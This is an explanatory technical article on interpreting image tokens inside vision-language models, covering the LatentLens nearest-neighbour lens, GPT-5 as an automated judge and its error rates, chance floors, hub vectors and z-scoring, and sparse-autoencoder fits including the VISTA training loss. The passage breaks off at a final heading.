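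LatentLens compares the same token with stored vectors from phrases like "stone tower with gold clocks". If each of the five words is one token, this phrase supplies up to 40 vectors, one per word at each of the eight layers. The image token is closer to the vector for "clocks" than to the one for "with". In Krojer and colleagues' examples for such a patch, LatentLens matched the token to "gray tower with multiple clocks" at the input and still to phrases such as "large tower with clocks" in later layers.

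The tower is a favourable case, so they also published the results of all three lenses for 20 image tokens chosen at random from ten VLMs. Here are four of those tokens, each with one of its top three LatentLens phrases. I left out entries that do not display.

| Model and layer | LatentLens | Embedding lookup | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 with CLIP, input | "cup and saucer on a wooden table" | "planted", "opies", "avou" | "uzey", "t'ôi" |
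| OLMo with CLIP, layer 16 | "older man sitting on wooden bench" | "him", "men", "Boys" | "minority", "mostly", "oya" |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP, layer 16 | "framed pencil sketch on wall" | "There", "div", "-cut" | "fdc" |
| LLaMA3 with CLIP, layer 24 | "tan/ yellow dog laying across young girls lap" | "Gold", "gold", "white" | "GOLD", "ConverterF…", "HEST" |

Embedding lookup does reasonably well in the second and fourth rows, and LatentLens sometimes fails too. For a token from Qwen2 with DINOv2 at layer 8, one of LatentLens's top phrases included "probably 3 [ though the one", which describes nothing.

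The match with the yellow dog phrase is almost certainly on the colour, because another top match for the same token was a phrase with "lime green, apricot orange", and both vocabulary lenses returned "gold". The stored vector for "yellow" cannot reflect "dog", which comes later in the phrase. Someone who read the whole phrase might still be misled into thinking the patch showed a dog.

### Which corpus, which layers, whose language model

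Krojer and colleagues first tried Conceptual Captions, a large set of image captions from the web. Krojer said in a talk that the captions were so long and random that the matches were sometimes unrelated to the picture. Visual Genome's phrases are short and usually about one thing, so a stored vector contains less irrelevant context.

For the method's software library, Krojer and colleagues switched to a general corpus of 117,000 sentences. A language model wrote them, five for each of about 23,000 common concepts. The corpus is meant for other kinds of vectors as well as image tokens, and users can replace it with texts from their own field.

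The eight layers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end (30 and 31 in a 32-layer model). The index has no vectors from the input, where words have no context yet and each vector would be a row of the input embedding matrix.

Krojer recalled in the talk that he had originally planned to compare each image token only with text vectors from the same layer, rather than search all eight layers at once. A bug instead compared every token with one fixed layer, probably layer 8, and the descriptions were good even for tokens at the input. This was the first sign of what the paper calls the Mid-Layer Leap, in which image tokens at the input most resemble text from the middle layers. A same-layer search would have missed it, because at the input such a search amounts to embedding lookup.

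An index works only for the language model that produced it. The nine VLMs that Krojer and colleagues trained need three indexes, because they use three frozen language models, each paired with three vision encoders. Qwen2-VL's developers also fine-tuned the language model, so Krojer and colleagues ran the phrases through that fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so an index from the original Qwen2 might have given poor matches even if image and text were close together inside the VLM.

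The fine-tuned index limits what a match can show, because training on pictures may have moved the text vectors towards the image tokens as well as the image tokens towards the text vectors. A close match in Qwen2-VL is therefore evidence only about the finished VLM. Testing whether image tokens resemble the hidden states of a model that learned only from text requires VLMs with frozen language models.

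### How large the index has to be

Building the index takes about 13 hours in total, including about two hours of GPU time to run the phrases through one language model. The index takes up 26 GB, even with each number stored in a single byte. Once it is loaded, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image. The logit lens and embedding lookup need no such preparation, and ICML's reviewers objected to the resources the index requires.

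The paper's figures for the size of the index are not entirely consistent. The paper reports about 2.5 million vectors per layer, but 26,862 vocabulary entries with at most 20 vectors each would give no more than 537,240.

A much smaller index works nearly as well. Krojer and colleagues drew random subsets of the stored vectors and tested them on three model pairs at four layers, from the input to the end of the model. As before, a token counts as interpretable if the judge, GPT-5, accepts at least one of the top five words.

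| Share of stored vectors | Interpretable image tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

The full index scored slightly below the 10% sample, so differences of about a point are probably noise. Keeping only 1% of the vectors shrinks the index to about 250 MB and lowers the score by about four points, which seems a good tradeoff for most purposes.

Krojer and colleagues suggest that a smaller corpus makes the descriptions less precise without changing whether a token is interpretable. That is plausible, but this test cannot confirm it, because the judge can accept both precise and general words. If a small index has no vector for "belfry" and returns "building" instead, the score can stay the same. The drop to 58.4% also shows that a small enough index reduces the number of tokens that count as interpretable.

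All four indexes also came from the same phrases. The test shows that the method can work with fewer vectors from Visual Genome, but not how much the results would change with a corpus on a different subject.

### What the corpus cannot return

LatentLens can return only words and phrases from its corpus. If Visual Genome has no phrase about a laboratory instrument, LatentLens will still return five neighbours for an image token of that instrument, perhaps phrases about kitchen equipment. Krojer and colleagues expect worse descriptions for specialised scientific images and non-Western settings.

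The corpus can also distort conclusions about what image tokens represent in general. Between 45% and 50% of the matched words were nouns, but Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because Visual Genome's phrases mostly name objects. Knowing the share of nouns among the stored vectors would help in interpreting the result. If that share is also close to half, the matches are weak evidence that image tokens represent objects more than other things.

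Limiting each entry to 20 vectors stops very common words from filling the index, but it also discards most of the contexts in which those words appear. A phrase returned for "dog", for example, is the best of 20 random ones, and a discarded phrase might have fit the picture better.

### What the phrase adds to the word

Krojer and colleagues checked by hand whether the phrases are useful, using 50 random cases in which the judge had accepted the top match. In each case, they decided whether including the words before the match gave a better description than the matched word alone. The added words helped in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. For example, "large stone tower with gold clocks" fits its patch better than "clocks".

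With 50 cases, the 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The sample contains only successful matches, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often phrases mislead across all image tokens. When the word is wrong, its context is unlikely to be much better.

Some of the phrases are oddly specific. One token matched the word "behind" in a sentence about a pair posing in branded aprons, with a large blue car parked behind them. The match may reflect one thing being behind another, or it may depend on the car or the people. The phrase alone does not show which part of the context made the vectors similar.

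### Writing better phrases

If the index lacks a good phrase for a token, researchers can try to generate one. Krojer and colleagues did this for 20 image tokens from OLMo with CLIP at layer 16, all with matches that the judge had accepted. In each of six rounds, GPT-4o wrote 20 variations on the top five phrases, and the five with the highest cosine similarity to the image token went into the next round. GPT-4o changed only the words before the target word, since later words cannot affect the target word's vector.

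After the search, similarity rose for 17 of the 20 tokens, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.017. One of the larger gains was from 0.415 for "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" to 0.463 for "grand arched beige building". For seven tokens, the best-matching word changed, for example from "beef" in a phrase about a sign to "meats".

The search tried up to 120 new phrases per token and kept the highest-scoring one, so some increase was expected. The changes of word are more interesting because they suggest that a fitting word can score lower than a worse one when none of its 20 stored contexts suits the picture.

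It is less clear whether the new phrases describe the pictures better. The largest increase in cosine similarity among the published examples, 0.052, came from replacing "shiny red apples with bright green leaves" with "colorful stamen against green leaves". Both phrases mention green leaves, but the higher similarity does not establish whether the picture shows apples or a stamen.

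## Judging whether a description fits the image

Someone has to compare the words with the picture to know whether a description such as "apples" or "stamen" fits. Krojer and colleagues trained nine VLMs and applied three lenses to 100 image patches per model at nine layers, which gave them about 24,300 lists of words to check. GPT-5 judged all of them, so every percentage of interpretable tokens they report depends on its judgments.

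### What GPT-5 sees

For each list, GPT-5 gets the full image with a red box drawn on it, a close-up of the boxed area, and the five words. The box covers the patch and its eight neighbours. In a 24 by 24 grid, the box spans an eighth of the image's width and height, so a word that fits the box may describe only a neighbouring patch.

GPT-5 is prompted to sort the related words under three labels. The examples below are for a patch on the ear of a brown dog lying on a sofa.

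| Label | What the word names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Something visible in the box, including colours, textures and written text | "ear", "brown", "fur" |
| Abstract | A concept, feeling or activity connected with what is there | "pet", "sleepy" |
| Global | Something visible elsewhere in the picture but not in the box | "sofa", "cushion" |

The token counts as interpretable if GPT-5 assigns any label to at least one of the five words. "Sofa" would be enough for the patch on the dog's ear, even if the other four words were nonsense.

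Accepting "sofa" is reasonable because the token over the ear may contain information about the sofa. But GPT-5 has only the picture and the words, so it can't distinguish a lens that read "sofa" from the token from one that returned the word by chance. Chance matches are more likely when the picture contains many objects. With global words included, the score measures whether the words relate to the image, not whether they describe the patch.

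The abstract label is also broad, since it includes "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". Across ten models, Krojer and colleagues found that 65% of the LatentLens interpretations were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global.

GPT-5 receives only the matched words from the phrases that LatentLens returns. In earlier versions of the judge, whole phrases led it to find associations where there may have been none. Leaving them out also lets the same prompt work for all three lenses. However, GPT-5 still gets full words from LatentLens but sometimes only fragments from the vocabulary lenses. It can accept "belfry" but would probably reject the fragment "elf", even if both lenses had picked up the same thing. Part of LatentLens's lead may therefore come from returning complete words, which helps a reader but is weak evidence about what the image token contains.

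### Matching against COCO labels

COCO's object labels make a judge unnecessary. The test is whether a word such as "dog" is among the image's labels, so anyone who repeats it gets the same answer. Fan and colleagues used this test to compare embedding lookup with the logit lens.

Judging descriptions by COCO labels limits the correct answers to a very small set of words. COCO has 80 categories, and a lens that returns one token at a time can match only those whose names are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) could use 56 of the 80 for three of their VLMs and 51 for the fourth. A lens gets no credit for correctly naming a colour, a material or the text on a sign.

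Fixed labels make it easy to test for false positives. Feucht and colleagues built a lens from the attention heads that a VLM uses to read printed text. For most of their models, they tested it on 512 pictures that contained a given object and 512 that didn't, recording the highest probability the lens gave to the object's name at any image token. A lens that returns "person" for every photograph would do badly on this test, because it would give "person" just as high a probability in pictures without people.

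They also replaced the chosen heads with random ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the lens's map of an object and the object's true outline was 0.190 with the chosen heads and 0.167 with random heads. The ordinary logit lens scored 0.161, slightly worse than the random heads.

Feucht and colleagues left out accuracy, the share of image tokens that the map classifies correctly. Only 15.7% of the tokens in their test were on the object in question, so a map that never marked anything would be 84.3% accurate.

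### How often GPT-5 agrees with people

GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of cases. Krojer and colleagues annotated 1,020 word lists themselves: 360 from embedding lookup, 360 from the logit lens and 300 from LatentLens. Each list had an average of 1.8 annotators, and the majority decided whether at least one word was related to the image.

Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that would arise by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

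$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The reported kappa is 0.68. Solving for the chance agreement gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.844 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.51.$$

Two judges who each accepted 42% of the lists at random would agree about 51% of the time ($0.42^2 + 0.58^2 \approx 0.51$). That acceptance rate is plausible here because the average score of the three lenses, weighted by the number of lists from each, is about 40%. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators much more often than a judge that guessed, or one that rejected every list, which would have agreed with them only about 60% of the time.

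The annotators also invented one of the three lenses, and strings of code or broken characters in a list would often have shown them which lens it came from. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other. GPT-5 is as good as a person if two people agree on 85% of such lists, but it makes many avoidable mistakes if they agree on 97%.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the scores

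Mistakes by a judge don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, separate the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the chance that it accepts something it should accept, from its specificity $q_0$, the chance that it rejects something it should reject. If the true rate is $\theta$, the expected score is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

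When few items deserve acceptance, wrong acceptances dominate and the score is too high. When most deserve it, wrong rejections dominate and the score is too low. For a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad items and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the crossover is at a true rate of 75%. With known error rates, one can work backwards:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If GPT-5 is right 84.4% of the time on good and bad lists alike, LatentLens's average of 68% across the 15 VLMs would correspond to a true rate of 76%. The true rate would be 24% for embedding lookup, compared with the reported 32%, and 12% for the logit lens, compared with 24%. LatentLens's lead would therefore be larger than reported.

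That assumption cannot be right for every set of lists. It implies that GPT-5 wrongly accepts 15.6% of bad lists, so no lens could average much below that. Yet the logit lens averaged 7.1% on LLaMA3 with SigLIP. GPT-5 evidently rarely accepts lists of code and broken characters. It probably disagrees with people mostly on lists of ordinary words, where it is harder to decide whether "wall" or "standing" relates to the picture. LatentLens returns more of these lists than the other lenses do.

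The single kappa for all three lenses could hide this. For example, if GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 90% of the 720 lists from the vocabulary lenses, the published total would imply agreement on only 71% of the 300 lists from LatentLens. If GPT-5 and the annotators each accepted 68% of those 300, kappa for LatentLens would be about 0.33. These percentages are invented, and a separate figure for each lens would show how accurate they are.

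*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can be much more reliable on one system's answers than on another's. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions and summarised its reliability as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The result was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one biology comparison clearly favoured the wrong model.

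LatentLens leads the other lenses by 36 points or more on average, so that ranking is unlikely to reverse. Smaller differences, such as those between two models under the same lens, are less certain because one model's words may be easier for the judge to assess.

### What a lens can score by luck

Five words give a lens five chances. If each has a probability $p$ of fitting the picture by accident, and the words are independent, the chance that at least one fits is

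$$1 - (1 - p)^5.$$

| Chance that one word fits | Chance that at least one of five fits |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% |

Krojer and colleagues report a result similar to the one in the first row. They retrained the projector between CLIP and OLMo-7B and tested it after 100 of its 12,000 training steps (800 examples). Using LatentLens, they found 11.7% of the image tokens interpretable, with similar rates in the early and later layers.

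The words in real lists are more closely related than the formula assumes. If "clock" fits, "clocks" and "tower" probably do too, so chance matches are concentrated in fewer lists. Each word's chance of matching would then have to be higher than 2.5% to reach 11.7%.

The floor depends on which words a lens returns, so a score above 12% doesn't necessarily reflect information about the image. A barely trained projector produces vectors whose neighbours could be almost any words in the corpus, and most words don't fit a given photograph. A lens that kept returning "white", "wall" and "outside" would score much higher without using any information from the token.

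Krojer and colleagues found something similar when they trained OLMo with CLIP on a single type of question, "Where is [object]?", to which the answer was always "top" or "bottom". None of the top five neighbours matched those of the model trained on captions, yet GPT-5 judged about 38% of the image tokens interpretable, compared with 72.3% for the captioning model. When they also trained the language model, the figure was about 42%. The words GPT-5 accepted were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

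"Upper" might be a correct reading. The model had to learn to tell whether objects were near the top of the picture, so its image tokens may well represent height. "Outside" is harder to defend, because it fits nearly every patch of every outdoor photograph. By the formula above, a 9% chance of each word fitting would produce a score of 38%.

Krojer and colleagues conclude from this experiment that image tokens become interpretable only when the training task involves language, and the drop of 34 points supports this. But the experiment also shows that a score of 38% can come almost entirely from words that hardly distinguish one picture from another, so the 33 to 35% that LatentLens averaged on two of the larger off-the-shelf VLMs is hard to interpret.

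For the models trained on captions, the most obvious generic words cannot explain scores around 70%. The published word counts cover ten models, or roughly 9,000 judged tokens. The most frequent abstract words, "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", appeared 279 times in total, so they account for at most about 3% of the tokens. The four most frequent colours (black, white, gray and brown) appeared 615 times, which adds at most 7%. It is still unknown how often moderately common words like "building", "trees" and "man" would fit a photograph chosen at random.

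### One hundred patches per layer

Each point on the curves that Krojer and colleagues plot comes from 100 patches, a number they chose to limit the cost of GPT-5. For a score of 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

so the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. If two layers or two models used separate samples, the margin on the difference between them is about 13 points. Using the same patches at every layer makes comparisons between layers more precise, but it also means that averaging nine layers reduces the error by less than one might expect.

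Nearly all of the 81 LatentLens scores for the nine trained models, one for each model and layer, lie between 60% and 85%. If the true rate were 72% everywhere and every sample were independent, chance alone would typically put about 22 points between the highest and lowest scores. Chance could therefore explain most of the variation in these scores. The gaps between LatentLens and the logit lens in the early layers, often 40 points or more, are far too large to be noise.

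These margins assume that GPT-5 is always right. Correcting for its mistakes with the method Lee and colleagues propose divides the margin by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. With both rates at 84.4%, the divisor is 0.688 and the margin grows from 9 points to 13, before allowing for uncertainty about the error rates. Judging 1,000 patches instead of 100 would reduce the sampling margin to about 3 points, but it would not correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient.

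### Hubs

A nearest-neighbour search can also go wrong before anything reaches the judge, because some vectors, called hubs, come up as neighbours whatever the image shows. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, describes how to detect hubs by counting how often each vector $x$ appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others, written $O_k(x)$. Hubs have very high counts, while many other vectors, called antihubs, have a count of zero.

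Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. In many dimensions, random points are all about equally far from each other, so a point slightly closer to the centre is slightly closer to nearly every other point. Deleting a hub doesn't help, because the next most central point becomes a hub.

LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so its problem comes from direction. If all image tokens share a large component, any text vector that points along it will be close to all of them. Suppose the image tokens are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and the text vectors are "dog" at $(1, 2)$, "sky" at $(1, -2)$ and a hub at $(6, 0)$. The two image tokens differ only in their second number.

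| | "dog" | "sky" | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, 1)$ | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.995 |
| $(10, -1)$ | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.995 |

The hub is by far the closest match for both tokens. But the tokens still contain the information, since the first is closer to "dog" than to "sky" and the second is closer to "sky" than to "dog".

Subtracting each side's average reveals it. The average image token is $(10, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The average text vector is $(2.67, 0)$, so "dog" becomes $(-1.67, 2)$, "sky" becomes $(-1.67, -2)$ and the hub becomes $(3.33, 0)$.

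| | "dog" | "sky" | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0 |
| $(0, -1)$ | −0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

The first token now matches "dog" and the second "sky".

The example also shows why a high cosine similarity is poor evidence on its own. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that real embeddings are often off-centre, which can inflate the similarity between unrelated vectors. For random vectors centred on zero, Lopez Fune derives that cosines shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in $m$ dimensions, so a typical value with 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016. A similarity of 0.4 is far above that, but off-centre vectors may reach it even if they are unrelated.

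In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported hubs in the three off-the-shelf models whose LatentLens scores had dropped most between layers: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. They corrected this by z-scoring, which subtracts the average in each dimension and then divides by the standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The averages and standard deviations are calculated separately for image tokens and text vectors, using inputs outside the test. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because if one dimension varies by hundreds and another by ones, the cosine depends almost entirely on the larger, even after subtracting the averages. With the correction, the three models' scores stayed at roughly 50 to 80% at all layers. The update doesn't give results for subtracting the averages alone, so it is unclear how much each step contributes.

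Z-scoring also changes what a match means. Before z-scoring, a close match shows that an image token lies near a text vector inside the model. Afterwards, it shows that the token differs from the average image token in much the same way as the matched word differs from the average word. Such a match is still a good basis for a description, but it is weaker evidence that the language model receives something resembling text.

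Hubs lowered the scores of these three models, presumably because the hub words rarely fitted the pictures. A hub for "background" or "white" could raise a score instead, because those words fit many pictures, and there would be no dip in the curve to reveal it. The few generic words that kept appearing in the top-or-bottom model may be an example.

Feucht and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied LatentLens and the same GPT-5 judge to four VLMs, using one patch from each of 100 COCO images. Some of the nearest neighbours, mainly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, were blank spaces with high cosine similarity, so they searched for 32 neighbours and kept the first five that weren't blank. This removes the obviously meaningless results, but it would not remove a hub with a real word attached.

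Their own lens then scored 40.5 points higher than LatentLens on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, averaged over layers, and about the same or higher on the other three models. Two months later, Krojer and colleagues found hubs in LLaVA-NeXT-34B, among other models, so repeating the comparison with z-scoring may remove much of that gap.

The same word can keep coming back even without hubs. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40% of image tokens at the input have no image-specific meaning, and many of these are nearly identical from one picture to the next. Identical tokens share a nearest neighbour however well the text vectors are spread out. Z-scoring cannot fix that, because the tokens have no differences to bring out.

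### Controls worth running

Four inexpensive checks would make scores of this kind much easier to interpret.

- Shuffled images: show GPT-5 the five words from one picture next to a box on another. If 72% of lists pass with the right picture and 30% with the wrong one, then 30% is the floor for that model and lens. Neither Krojer and colleagues nor Feucht and colleagues report this test for the GPT-5 judge. The closest is Feucht and colleagues' comparison of pictures with and without an object, which covers only COCO labels.
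- An untrained projector: run the whole procedure with random weights between the vision encoder and the language model. Krojer and colleagues' test after 100 training steps comes close, but it covers one model pair, and the projector had already learned from 800 examples.
- Neighbour counts: list how often each text vector appears among the top five across thousands of image tokens. This needs no judge. Krojer and colleagues report that hubs exist in three models but give no counts, so readers cannot check the other twelve.
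- A concrete-only score: count a token only if at least one word names something visible in the box. Krojer and colleagues published the overall mix of labels, but not the share of tokens with a concrete word. GPT-5 has already labelled the words, so they could calculate this without any new judgments, although their validation covers only the yes-or-no verdict and not the labels.

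## Reading image tokens through learned features

An image token over a brown dog on a sofa may represent "dog", "brown" and "indoors" at the same time. The lenses described so far compare the whole token with text vectors, so they can return only words whose vectors contain a similar mixture. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits a hidden state into parts, many of which have a label in words.

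### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of one layer of a larger model. It processes each hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ in three steps:

1. Compute a score for each of several thousand features, and set every negative score to zero.
2. Keep the few features that are still active, often fewer than a hundred.
3. Rebuild the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its score.

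Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoding and the rebuilding as

$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,E(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the two $\mathbf{b}$ vectors are learned offsets. Training minimises

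$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \|E(\mathbf{x})\|_1.$$

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is the sum of all the scores, so the SAE learns to keep few features active.

In an invented example, hidden states have three numbers and an SAE has two features, "dog" at $(1, 0, 0)$ and "brown" at $(0, 1, 0)$. The hidden state of "dog" in "a brown dog" is $(3, 2, 0)$. The SAE gives "dog" a score of 3 and "brown" a score of 2, and its copy is perfect. An image token at $(3, 2, 4)$ gets the same two scores, but the copy is still $(3, 2, 0)$, so the squared error is 16. Both labels are right, but the SAE misses the token's largest component.

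Features start without names, so researchers give a language model the passages where a feature was most active and have it write a short description, such as "terms and concepts related to birds". The website Neuronpedia hosts these descriptions for several public SAEs.

Most of these SAEs were trained only on text, which makes them a useful test for image tokens. A text SAE is roughly a list of the parts that make up a language model's hidden states when it processes text. If image tokens consist of the same parts, the SAE should rebuild them about as well as it rebuilds text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues gave some reason to expect this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained SAEs on text in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and found features that also responded to images.

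As with LatentLens, the test is cleanest when the language model stays frozen, because fine-tuning on pictures could itself cause a poor fit.

### Three measures of fit

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the fit in three ways, and Kravets and colleagues adopted all three. For the $N$ image tokens $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_N$ of a picture at layer $\ell$, the reconstruction error is

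$$\mathrm{Err}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\mathbf{v}_i - \hat{\mathbf{v}}_i\big\|^2.$$

An SAE could achieve a low error by activating thousands of features a little, which would explain nothing. The share of active features guards against this:

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{d_{\text{SAE}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|E(\mathbf{v}_i)\big\|_0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the scores that are not zero and $d_{\text{SAE}}$ is the total number of features. Both papers call this "sparsity", although a high value means that the features are not sparse. In one of Kravets and colleagues' tests, the share was 0.48% for text and 0.42% for image tokens. With 16,000 features, that would be about 77 and 67 active features per token.

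Neither measure involves the labels. For the matching rate, the researchers take the three most active features across all of a picture's image tokens and ask a multimodal model whether at least one label fits the picture:

$$\mathrm{Match}_\ell = \frac{\text{pictures with at least one fitting label}}{\text{pictures tested}}.$$

The matching rate is scored per picture, so one token over a dog can produce a match even if the features of the other 255 tokens make no sense. A matching rate of 63% is therefore a much weaker result than a LatentLens score of 63%, which counts individual tokens.

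Some features are active on almost everything, and a vague label on one could match many pictures. Venhoff and colleagues removed features that were active on more than 5% of their images or more than 0.5% of the text used to write the labels. This reduces generic matches, much as removing hubs does for nearest neighbours.

### A late fit in Gemma-2

Venhoff and colleagues joined the CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 26 layers, and trained only a linear projector between them. They trained it on the image-caption pairs from LLaVA's first training stage, then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The resulting VLM was usable but not strong. It got 72.6% right on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose training also updated the language model, got 87%.

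Google had already released text SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, so Venhoff and colleagues could compare image tokens with text at each layer. As a baseline, they wrote the relevant facts from each picture into a text prompt and ran it through the same language model without the picture. They measured reconstruction error and the share of active features on 5,000 examples, and the matching rate on 1,000, with GPT-4o judging the matches.

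In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and activated too many features, and the features' labels rarely matched the image. All three measures improved with depth and converged at around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the language model gradually maps image tokens onto its text features, and that the projector's output vectors are poorly matched to the model's early layers.

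The SAEs came from the base version of Gemma-2-2B, while the VLM used the instruction-tuned version. That mismatch probably raises the error a little, but it also affects the text baseline, so it cannot explain why image tokens fit worse than text in the early layers.

The result is more convincing because the error fell and the matching rate rose at about the same depth. The falling error alone could mean that image tokens had become shorter or simpler, but the rising matching rate shows that the features that became active in later layers were related to the picture. However, the experiment covers only one encoder and one small language model.

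### Training the projector to fit the SAE

Kravets and colleagues repeated the experiment with three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B) and three vision encoders (CLIP, plus DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which learned from images without captions). Both Gemma models again showed a late fit, but LLaMA did not. Its image tokens still had a high error and too many active features at the last layer, and the matching rate stayed low throughout.

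They then changed the training. Their method, VISTA, adds the reconstruction error to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\|\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(\mathbf{v}^\ell) - \mathbf{v}^\ell\big\|^2.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss, $\mathbf{v}^\ell$ is an image token at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the new term applies, normally the first five. The vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs stay frozen, so training updates only the projector.

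With VISTA, image tokens had about the same error and share of active features as text from the first layer, in both LLaMA and Gemma. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the matching rate roughly tripled on average. Although the projector had learned mostly from photographs, the rate was 58% on 500 clip-art images, sketches, paintings and similar pictures, compared with 63% on the usual images.

The drop in reconstruction error is expected, since VISTA trains the projector to reduce it. The matching rate is better evidence because the loss does not use the labels. A projector could lower the error by mapping every patch to the same easily reconstructed vector, but then the labels would not match the image and the model could not answer questions about it.

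VISTA shows that a projector trained with an extra loss can produce image tokens that consist of text features. The models trained without that loss are direct evidence that ordinary projectors often don't. Kravets and colleagues also report that editing text features at chosen patches changed the model's answers, but this worked well only with the extra loss, and mainly with DINOv2.

*SAVERA* (2026) takes trained alignment further by sharing one encoder between vision, the projected image vectors and text, and adding a training objective that brings image-side features closer to those from captions. As with VISTA, a good fit after such training partly reflects how well the training worked.

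The extra loss also affects how well the models answer questions. The table gives the percentage of correct POPE answers without and with it.

| Vision encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.6 → 79.3 | 83.1 → 76.4 | 76.3 → 79.2 |
| DINOv2 | 76.6 → 76.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 | 76.6 → 84.2 |
| I-JEPA | 74.1 → 73.6 | 78.7 → 77.8 | 75.6 → 77.7 |

All the Gemma versions got worse, some only slightly, while all the LLaMA versions improved. On GQA, a broader test of questions about photographs, LLaMA with DINOv2 rose from 41.0% to 51.6%. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as a helpful regulariser in LLaMA, which would steer the projector away from solutions that fit the training data but work less well on new questions.

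Applying the loss at more layers of Gemma-2-2B raised the matching rate up to a point, but applying it at all 26 lowered the rate again, especially in the layers near the end. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers because this kept the benchmark scores closest to those of the unconstrained model.

### Why a poor fit can hide a meaningful token

LLaMA-3.1 shows that image tokens can carry useful information even when SAEs reconstruct them poorly. Without the extra loss, its image tokens never came to resemble text according to the SAEs. Yet with DINOv2 it answered 76.6% of the POPE questions correctly, the same as Gemma-2-2B, whose image tokens did eventually fit. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the POPE questions are about objects that are absent.

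Using another lens, LatentLens, on a close relative of this model, Krojer and colleagues found 62% of image tokens interpretable when LLaMA3-8B was paired with SigLIP and 77% when it was paired with DINOv2. Their projectors had three layers instead of one and were trained on different captions, so their results don't contradict those for this model. But they make it unlikely that image tokens in LLaMA models are meaningless.

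The SAEs may also account for some of the difference between Gemma and LLaMA. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the public Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which activates a feature when its score passes a learned threshold. The LLaMA-3.1 SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. A strict TopK rule would give every token the same number of active features, but Kravets and colleagues found more for image tokens than for text tokens, so they presumably ran the LLaMA SAEs with a threshold. Either way, the comparison changes both the language model and the type of SAE.

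#### Long vectors

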